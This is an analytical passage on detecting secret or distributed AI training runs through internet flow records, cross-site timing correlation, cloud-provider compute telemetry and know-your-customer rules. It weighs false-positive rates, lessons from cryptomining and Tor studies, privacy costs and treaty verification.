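| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 1,400 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 16 | 1 in 16,000 |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,500 |

The largest runs would therefore be the easiest to find this way, and a run of seven sites would be almost impossible to find. The site counts are rough extrapolations from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Small sites also limit the size of the model, so the 101-site run would produce a worse model than the same computing power could in one place.

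### Why repeating the test may not help

Testing every line again the next day would remove most of the false alarms if the errors on the two days were independent. Only one in a million lines without training traffic would then be flagged both times, leaving 10 false alarms and 98 correct ones.

But errors on different days would not be independent, because whatever made an ordinary line look like training one day would probably still be there the next. A camera system that uploads equal files every 20 minutes would cause a false alarm every day. More observation removes random errors, but it can't separate two activities that produce the same traffic.

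An experiment with electricity use rather than network traffic shows how misleading an average error rate can be. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), researchers set three detection rules to a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary inference. They then tested the rules on five other loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, including one program unrelated to machine learning. Every rule classified all five as training in at least 97% of the recordings. The 1% rate applied only to the inference workloads used to set it.

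A country's internet carries many more kinds of traffic that resemble training than any test set includes. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be hard even to verify. An observer would need to test the detector on several hundred thousand lines known to carry no training traffic.

### A real search for rare traffic

The closest real-world test involved cryptomining, in which computers earn digital currency by solving puzzles. Most miners join a pool, whose server sends them work and collects the results. Like training, mining produces long-lasting, machine-driven traffic to a few addresses, and it is rare on most networks. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that ran for ten months on a university's 10 Gb/s internet connection.

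The detector found 105 mining-pool addresses before the commercial security systems on the same network did. About 18% of the mining connections it recorded used encryption. A detector can therefore find rare encrypted activity in a large volume of ordinary traffic, but the classifier could not have done so alone.

In July 2023, Xi and colleagues installed a new version of the classifier, which had a false-positive rate of 0.1% in offline tests. On the live network it flagged 2.2% of the traffic it examined, and nearly all of those alarms must have been false because mining was so rare. Two rival classifiers flagged more than 30% when the researchers added samples of the university's traffic to their tests. In the example, a rate of 2.2% would mean 220,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The comparison is loose because the classifier judged short stretches of traffic, not whole lines, but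 it shows that a false-positive rate can be much higher on a live network than in offline tests.

In a second stage, the software grouped the connections that had raised an alarm by their outside address. If more than 90% of an address's connections in this group had raised only one alarm, it treated the address as harmless. This made the system usable by cutting false alarms from around 100,000 a day to around 100. The software then ranked the remaining addresses, partly by how long connections to them lasted, and contacted suspicious servers while posing as a miner. A reply in the mining protocol confirmed the suspicion.

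Only part of this would carry over to detecting training. Judging an address by everyone who contacts it would work for a server used only for the run. But if the sites exchanged updates through a large storage company, as Covenant-72B's did, nearly all the other connections to the same addresses would be unrelated to training, and the filter would probably rule those addresses out. The operators of a secret run would also have no reason to let their server respond to unknown computers.

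The errors were persistent, and a limited number of popular services caused many of the alarms, so the list of harmless addresses grew quickly for about five days and then levelled off. A national observer could also learn to ignore common look-alikes, but its list would be much longer and would have to cover unusual private systems as well as popular services.

### Comparing sites with each other

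The best argument for detection is that an observer can compare lines with each other. In a blocking design, where sites wait for each other, a three-minute delay at one site makes the next burst three minutes late at every site. Sites in different cities then share a sequence of irregular delays that unrelated lines should not have.

A match in irregular delays is much stronger evidence than a shared period. Two unrelated systems that both send data every 46 minutes will keep matching, so watching them for longer adds no evidence. When the delays are irregular, the observer gets new evidence from every round.

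Suppose the length of each round varies at random by up to two minutes either way, and the observer counts two lines as matching if their intervals agree to within ten seconds. Two unrelated lines with the same average period would match in about one round in 12. The chance that they match ten times in a row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{62 \text{ billion}}$$

Ten matches are not enough for a whole country, because 10 million lines form 50 trillion pairs. If every line sent bursts like these, about 800 pairs would match ten times by chance. After 15 rounds, the expected number of chance matches would be well below one. At INTELLECT-1's pace, 15 rounds take about half a day.

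The calculation assumes that delays on unrelated lines are independent, which is often untrue. When a software company sends an update to thousands of customers, a delay at its server affects them all. Hospitals that train a shared model wait for each other just as the sites of a secret run do. Computers that follow a cryptocurrency receive each new block of transactions at nearly the same time, and the blocks arrive at irregular intervals. The cryptocurrency computers would be easy to exclude by the size of their transfers, but the hospitals might not be.

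MineHunter, an older mining detector, uses a similar idea, checking whether a connection's timing follows the creation of new blocks. When Xi and colleagues tested it against their own detector, it found 76% to 79% of the mining traffic, with false-positive rates of 3.3% to 9.2%. Those rates are thousands of times too high for a national search. MineHunter does not compare training sites, so its results can't be transferred directly, but they suggest that matching real traffic is much harder than the calculation implies.

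### What matching achieves on a realistic scale

Research on Tor gives better measurements of matching at scale. Tor hides which websites people visit by passing their encrypted traffic through three relays. An observer who sees traffic enter and leave the network can try to pair the two ends by timing and size, which researchers call flow correlation.

*InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way to do this. The software cuts each flow into 11 overlapping time windows, and a neural network turns each window into a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists when two flows are ends of the same connection. For each window on one side, the software finds the 32 most similar windows on the other. Each match counts as a vote for that pair of flows, with closer matches given more weight, and the software reports any pair that collects enough votes.

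The method scored 0.96 in the usual laboratory test, where every flow has a partner. The score measures how many reported matches are correct as the software finds more of the true ones, and 1 is perfect. The researchers then simulated what an observer with about 1% of Tor's capacity would see in ten minutes, which was 13,889 flows on one side and 36,300 on the other. Only 352 of the 504 million possible pairs were real. The method's score fell to 0.53, and an earlier method scored 0.42.

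A score of 0.53 is still far better than guessing, which would score less than one in a million. But the drop came mainly from the rarity of true pairs, and Hong and colleagues conclude that this low base rate is now the main obstacle to flow correlation at scale, rather than computing power. Excluding the neural network's running time, their method took 39 seconds to match about 200,000 flows on each side, compared with 573 seconds for the earlier method. If the time grew in proportion to the number of flows, their method would take roughly half an hour for 10 million flows on each side (calculated). The earlier method compares every possible pair, so it would need over two weeks.

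For the same reason, *Tracing the Chain* (2026) measures how many true matches its method finds when the false-positive rate is extremely low. The method is adapted from one for matching Tor traffic and is used to find intruders who hide behind a chain of computers. Average accuracy would be a poor measure for a search in which almost every comparison is between unrelated flows.

The base rate of true pairs depends on which lines the observer compares. The 100 training sites in the example form 4,950 true pairs, or about one in 10 billion of all the pairs in the country, which makes them 7,000 times rarer than the true pairs in the Tor simulation. If the observer first ran the single-line detector and compared only the 10,099 lines it flagged, 4,851 of the 51 million pairs would be true. The base rate would then be about one in 10,500, over a hundred times higher than in the Tor simulation.

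Combining the two steps is therefore much more promising than using either alone. A pairwise false-positive rate of one in a million would leave about 50 false pairs beside thousands of true ones. The true pairs would also form a cluster in which every site matches every other, while chance matches would be scattered. No one has shown that such a low rate is achievable for training traffic, and the flagged lines would be the hardest to tell apart because they all resemble training. *RECTor* (2025), another study of Tor, describes the same difficulty. Unrelated flows can closely resemble a true match when they come from the same website, and many flows have no partner because the observer sees only part of the network.

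Tor researchers have the timing of individual packets, which a provider's flow records lack. But they observe each connection only briefly, while a training run continues for weeks and gives an observer hundreds of rounds to compare.

### Which records the comparison needs

The observer needs records from enough of the sites. In the Tor simulation, both ends of a connection were visible from the best-placed single network for only 2.9% of connections, and from the best-placed internet exchange for 12.9%. A large training run is easier to detect because the observer can compare any two sites. A provider with 30% of the country's lines would serve about 30 of the 100 sites, which is enough for a clear cluster. It would serve only about two sites in a seven-site run, so the observer would need records from other providers. If the developer placed the sites in several countries, the observer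 would also need foreign records.

If one provider's clock is consistently a minute fast, the intervals between bursts are still correct. A clock that drifts or jumps is a bigger problem, as are records that give only five-minute totals, which would hide most delays of a minute or two. Long interruptions, such as INTELLECT-1's pauses for new sites, would still be visible in these coarse records, and several of them over a few weeks would make a distinctive pattern.

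Covenant-72B would be harder to match by its delays because its rounds were nearly equal in length. The observer would also have no direct connections between sites to follow, so they would have to find the sites among all the storage company's customers by the size and timing of their transfers.

Asynchronous training, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, removes much of the shared pattern because one site's delay need not hold up the others. Rahman describes an intermediate design, which combines the updates once a set share of the sites (such as 90%) has reported and adds late updates to the next batch. Most sites would then still begin each round together, and only the slowest would begin at different times.

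In the electricity experiment, two of the three detection rules caught asynchronous training in only 59% and 47% of recordings, while the third caught it in every recording. A design that evades one kind of detector therefore does not necessarily evade another. But asynchronous training produces little signal for a method that relies on sites waiting for each other.

### What researchers have concluded

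Kryś and colleagues are the most open to the idea that data volumes and addresses could reveal a run, though they expect detection to be difficult unless cloud providers share information. The analysis above supports both points, particularly for small runs.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is more pessimistic, stating that low-communication methods can make a site's computing and bandwidth profile "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". It cites Kryś and colleagues for these methods, but their paper argues only that detection would be hard. Ansari's statement is plausible for a site on a busy data-centre connection, but not for one on an ordinary home line.

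Rahman rates traffic monitoring by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness against both states and other developers, and advises against it. Rahman argues that encryption leaves only volume and routing to analyse, that the data rates are modest, and that a determined operator could alter the traffic patterns. Rahman rates chip registries and whistleblower rewards much higher, at least against non-state developers, and calls for more research into whether any method of detecting training could work.

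The argument about data rates is weaker than it looks because it compares a site's traffic with the speed a line can reach, not the amount people use. According to Rahman's simulator, a run could exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations with less than 40 Mb/s per site, which is below the average US upload speed of 57 Mb/s. But a site that averaged 40 Mb/s would transfer 13 TB a month, about 18 times as much as the average US cable household.

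None of these three verdicts is based on measurements of training traffic. Kryś and colleagues reason from published training methods, and Ansari relies on existing literature. Rahman's simulator estimates how well a model would train, but it does not test the "very low" rating, which is a separate judgement. The three papers also share sources and assumptions, so their agreement that detection would be difficult is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

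*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports Seferis and Fist's view that splitting a run among providers is detectable if someone can classify the work on each machine. That classification requires readings from the machines themselves, which an internet provider does not have.

Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power consumption. Network monitoring has a similar gap, because its measured error rates come from detecting cryptocurrency mining and Tor traffic. Those rates suggest that a national search would be very difficult, but they don't prove it impossible.

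### The privacy cost

A national search would examine everyone's communications records to find a few dozen or a few hundred lines. Even without content, records of when each household sends data and to which addresses can show when people are at home and which services they use. Comparing traffic between sites would make this privacy problem worse, because the comparison works best with precise records from several providers in one place. More detailed records would also make it easier to match the two ends of a Tor connection, which can expose journalists and dissidents as well as criminals.

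*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* collects warnings from other researchers that monitoring computing power could leak personal and commercial information, infringe civil liberties and give oppressive governments a new tool. Those warnings mostly concern cloud companies' customers, but a search of all internet traffic would affect far more people, most of whom own no AI chips. Rahman rates the burden that provider monitoring places on people not involved in training as "medium", which seems low for a search on this scale.

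If an investigator needed a day to check each line, 10,000 false alarms would take one person about 45 years, at 220 working days a year. The customers under investigation would include hospitals, research institutes and film studios, whose data may be especially sensitive. Investigators would have to repeat the checks whenever the detector or the traffic changed.

Providers could reduce the intrusion by running the first test on their own networks and sharing only the timing and volume of traffic on flagged lines, without names or addresses. Investigators would then need an identity only when several lines matched. This would keep most people's records from the government, but providers would still test every line and would have to be trusted not to use the results for anything else.

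Searching fewer lines would do more for both privacy and accuracy. If an observer could narrow the search to 100,000 business and data-centre lines that included all 100 sites, the detector in the example would raise about 100 false alarms for its 99 hits. The real number of false alarms would be higher because those lines carry most of the traffic that resembles training. The list would still be manageable, and the observer would not search the other 9.9 million customers' lines.

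## What can network records show once a site is suspected or a provider cooperates?

Investigating particular suspected sites is much easier than searching a whole country. The suspicion might come from a chip purchase, an informant or a cloud company that notices an odd customer. Investigators then have far fewer network lines to examine, can ask providers for more detailed records, and can search stored records for a site's partners.

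### The same detector on 1,000 sites

Suppose investigators have a list of 1,000 suspected sites, 10 of which belong to a secret run. The detector from the national example, which catches 99% of training sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of other lines, would find almost all 10 and raise about one false alarm. About ten in eleven alarms would be correct, compared with about one in a hundred nationally. The same detector's alarms are more reliable here because training sites make up 1 in 100 sites on the list but only 1 in 100,000 lines nationally.

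Most innocent sites on such a list would have AI chips, though, and some would run inference or train harmless models, so the detector would probably flag a larger share of them than of typical sites. The table shows the effect of higher false-positive rates. The middle rate is what the cryptomining classifier reached on a live network.

| False-positive rate | Training sites found | False alarms | Correct alarms |
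|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| 2.2% | 9.9 | 22 | 31% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |

Even in the last row, only about 109 sites need checking, which would take one investigator half a year at one site a day. The same rate would produce a million false alarms in the national search.

Comparing sites with each other also becomes easier, because a thousand sites form about 500,000 pairs, compared with 50 trillion for the whole country. If delays are as irregular and independent as in the earlier calculation, six rounds instead of 15 would bring the expected number of chance matches below one. At INTELLECT-1's pace, six rounds take less than five hours.

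None of this helps if the developer's sites are not on the list, and small sites are the hardest to list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% to specific facilities. Satellite images work well for facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from outside.

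Purchases are therefore a more promising lead, at least for large runs. Rahman estimates that hardware for a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, split into small sites, would cost $441 million, and argues that private buyers in market economies could not easily hide spending of that size. The seven-site run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would need only $6.3 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies could spend without attracting attention.

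### From one site to its partners

Once investigators name a customer, the access provider can record traffic on that customer's line without packet sampling and count it every second. This could reveal patterns that don't show up in ordinary records, such as INTELLECT-1's two-second heartbeats or a burst of traffic at each training step.

Investigators can also use stored flow records to examine a site's past traffic, as far back as the provider has kept them. A site may contact thousands of addresses in a month, but it probably exchanges terabytes with only a few. Investigators could sort the addresses by volume and check whether the timing of the largest exchanges matches a training run. They would then ask for the records of the sites at the other end.

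How quickly one site's records lead to the rest of the run depends on how the sites combine their updates. In a fixed ring of 20 sites, the first site's records reveal two neighbours, whose records together reveal two more, so finding every site takes ten steps. If each step requires a request to another provider and takes a week, the search would take ten weeks, longer than INTELLECT-1's 42-day run. INTELLECT-1's ring changed over time, so older records would contain additional partners and speed up the search.

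If the sites communicated through a central server, the investigators need only one more source, the server's own records. If the sites used cloud storage, as in Covenant-72B, the next source is the storage company's access records, if it kept any. A relay abroad could end the search if its operator refuses to help or keeps no records.

A suspected site may exchange large amounts of data with sites that have no part in the training run. It may, for example, send backups to another company, so investigators who followed every large transfer would soon be examining uninvolved businesses. Rahman warns that a regulator might not be able to prove that even the suspected site belongs to a distributed run.

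An inspection could supply that proof. Rahman notes that physical evidence from one site can expose the wider operation, but advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time because asynchronous training can continue after losing some of them. Inspectors could use flow records to identify which other buildings to visit on the same day, even if the records prove little by themselves.

### Detecting a run split among cloud accounts

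If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company already knows much of what an outside observer would have to infer. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose using this knowledge to detect compute structuring, the splitting of a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. The parts may run one after another, each continuing to train the model left by the one before, or in parallel, regularly exchanging updates. A developer might also disguise training as other work.

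Their method rests on five assumptions.

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record the chips a customer uses and for how long, the bandwidth between machines, memory use, and the volume of data uploaded and downloaded. They can estimate the number of operations without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
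- They report large workloads to each other or to a central body, under customer codes instead of legal names if necessary.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, because a slower run would produce an outdated model.

The first procedure classifies individual workloads, and it accepts a customer's statement that a job is training. Otherwise, it compares three quantities with fixed thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that reaches all three thresholds is classed as "training", one that reaches only one or two as "potentially training", and one that reaches none as "non-training". If the law requires developers to report runs above $10^{26}$ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at $10^{24}$, so that the procedure also catches parts of a larger run.

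The second procedure adds up the workloads of one customer.

1. It takes every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of the last, and collects the jobs that might be training.
2. It adds together jobs that ran one after another. If their total operations or combined speed reach the legal limits, it marks the customer for inspection.
3. It looks for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, $D$, and adds those together.
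4. It repeats the check for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.

For example, a developer might run four parallel jobs of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations each. Each job is below the reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ but large enough to count as potential training. If the jobs exchange enough data, the procedure counts them together as $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and flags the customer.

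The paper offers arguments but no experiments. The strongest argument is that splitting a training run into consecutive jobs doesn't reduce the total computing, so an observer can still uncover the run by adding the jobs together. Seferis and Fist also argue that a disguise can add activity but can't reduce the computing, speed or bandwidth that training needs. This is right for computing, but low-communication methods are designed to reduce the bandwidth.

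They reply that parallel jobs would still involve a large, regular exchange of data even after a thousandfold reduction. Newer designs spread the traffic out, so the exchange may no longer be regular. Whether the volume is large enough depends on $D$. They would base $D$ on the model's size and the number of updates, then lower it by "few orders of magnitude".

Covenant-72B gives a rough test of $D$. Ordinary training of a model that size for as many steps would produce about 24,000 TB of 16-bit gradients per copy, and setting $D$ a thousand times lower gives a limit of 24 TB. Two Covenant-72B sites that took part throughout would have exchanged about 22 TB, counting both directions, which is just under the limit (calculated). A limit of 2.4 TB would catch them, but an ordinary company could also exceed it with backups over the same three months.

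Very small sites could escape even earlier. A server with eight H100s performs about $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 18 months at full speed, which is below the suggested limit of $10^{24}$. It is also too slow to reach the speed limit, and if it is the only server in the building, it has no local link that could reach the bandwidth limit. The first procedure would therefore label it "non-training", and the second would never include it in a total. About 270 such servers could perform $10^{26}$ operations in that time, though a real run would need more because no site works at full speed. Seferis and Fist accept that many small workloads with little communication would be harder to detect, and suggest that checks built into the hardware may then be needed.

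The method is more convincing for a run divided into a few large parts. Even then, the second procedure starts from a customer's identity, so it would treat four jobs under four apparently unrelated company names as the work of four customers and would not add them together.

### Why cloud companies would have to share information

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks modelled on those of banks. A cloud company would verify the legal identity, directors and ultimate owners of any customer whose computing approached a threshold, initially set near the amount used for GPT-4. It would count chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would also report high-risk customers to the government. One possible warning sign would be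 large data transfers to or from a country of concern.

A developer that rented 40% of the threshold amount from each of three companies would trigger no warning at any of them, although its total would be 120% of the threshold. Similarly, when US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began dividing their money among accounts and days. Egan and Heim therefore want cloud companies to compare customers. Checks on ultimate owners would make it harder to divide a run among shell companies.

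Network records have the same gap. A cloud company may see a customer's servers exchange terabytes with an address at a competitor, but only the competitor knows who rents the machine at that address.

US competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals. Egan and Heim note that US regulators have said properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend similar guidance for AI computing. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The companies could use it to find shared owners, and perhaps to match the addresses that suspicious workloads contact.

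Identity checks alone would not guarantee compliance. Egan and Heim note that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 fine in 1985. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that a 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Kryś and colleagues judged later that year that work on customer identification was moving too slowly to deal with compute structuring.

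### The place of network evidence in a treaty

Proposals for verifying an international AI agreement give traffic between sites a minor role. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence, the category that covers intercepted traffic.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a data centre's external traffic a weak signal, because the exchange of gradients stays on the internal network and only occasional downloads and uploads use the external connection. That is true of a run at one site but not of low-communication training, where an observer might see more than they suggest. They also point out that a determined operator could conceal the signal, which is a problem in both cases.

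*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two proposals that include signals intelligence. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor data between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes signals intelligence. Signals intelligence can work without the other side's cooperation, but outsiders find its results hard to check, and Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear. An agency may also be reluctant to show how it obtained a recording, so intercepted traffic may be more useful for choosing where to inspect than for proving a violation to other governments.

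The other proposal, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, relies mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Intelligence agencies would help find undeclared data centres, but the paper says the search for secret facilities is too unreliable to support a treaty by itself.

Network records could be more useful at declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a recording device that would compute a short code, called a hash, from the traffic and store it with the time. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the stored hashes. An operator that had declared only inference but sent pseudo-gradients would be unable to explain that traffic. The hashes would be much stronger evidence than flow records because they depend on the content of the traffic as well as its size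 and timing.

Flow records can show that certain sites exchanged data in step, how much they exchanged, and when the exchanges began and ended. They can't show which model the sites trained, what data it learned from or how capable it is. Observers can only infer that the sites were training a model at all, and similar inferences from electricity use produced false alarms in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

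Combined with other evidence, the records could still put an upper bound on the size of a run. Suppose purchase records show 16 H100s at each of 20 sites, and network records show that the sites exchanged data in step for 60 days. Those chips could perform about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations at full speed, or about $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ at a more realistic 40% of full speed (calculated). The sites might have exceeded the strictest training limit among the eight proposals, $10^{24}$ operations, but could not have come close to the most permissive, $10^{27}$.

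### Secrecy, uncooperative countries and private machines

Cloud customers may object that these records expose commercial secrets. Even if the records contain no content, a competitor could use them to learn when a company is training, how many sites it uses and perhaps roughly how large its model is. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme uses only identity information and high-level measurements, without access to customers' code or data. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to activities that use thousands of chips for months, which would spare most businesses. But that limit conflicts with the search for small sites, because investigators may have to examine many small customers to learn which ones belong to a large run.

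A developer can also move to a country that does not cooperate. Egan and Heim acknowledge that strict American rules could drive customers to such places. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. As a last resort, the United States could withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate. This pressure would probably work better on countries that host foreign companies' data centres than on a government that is secretly training a model itself and can order its providers to say nothing.

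Seferis and Fist argue that cooperation is easier because there are few large cloud companies, and that these companies might share information voluntarily. However, a company needs an enormous data centre only if it hosts a frontier run in one place. A developer using low-communication methods could rent from dozens of smaller companies, some of them in countries with no reporting rules.

Privately owned machines fall outside any scheme that relies on cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that the rules could eventually cover large companies' own chips, and a registry of purchases could cover other owners. The registry would need to miss very few chips, because Rahman's 101-site run on the scale of GPT-4 needs only 1,616, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. No cloud company would have records of privately owned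 machines, so their internet providers' flow records might be the only outside evidence that they work together. Investigators would still need some other reason to request those records.
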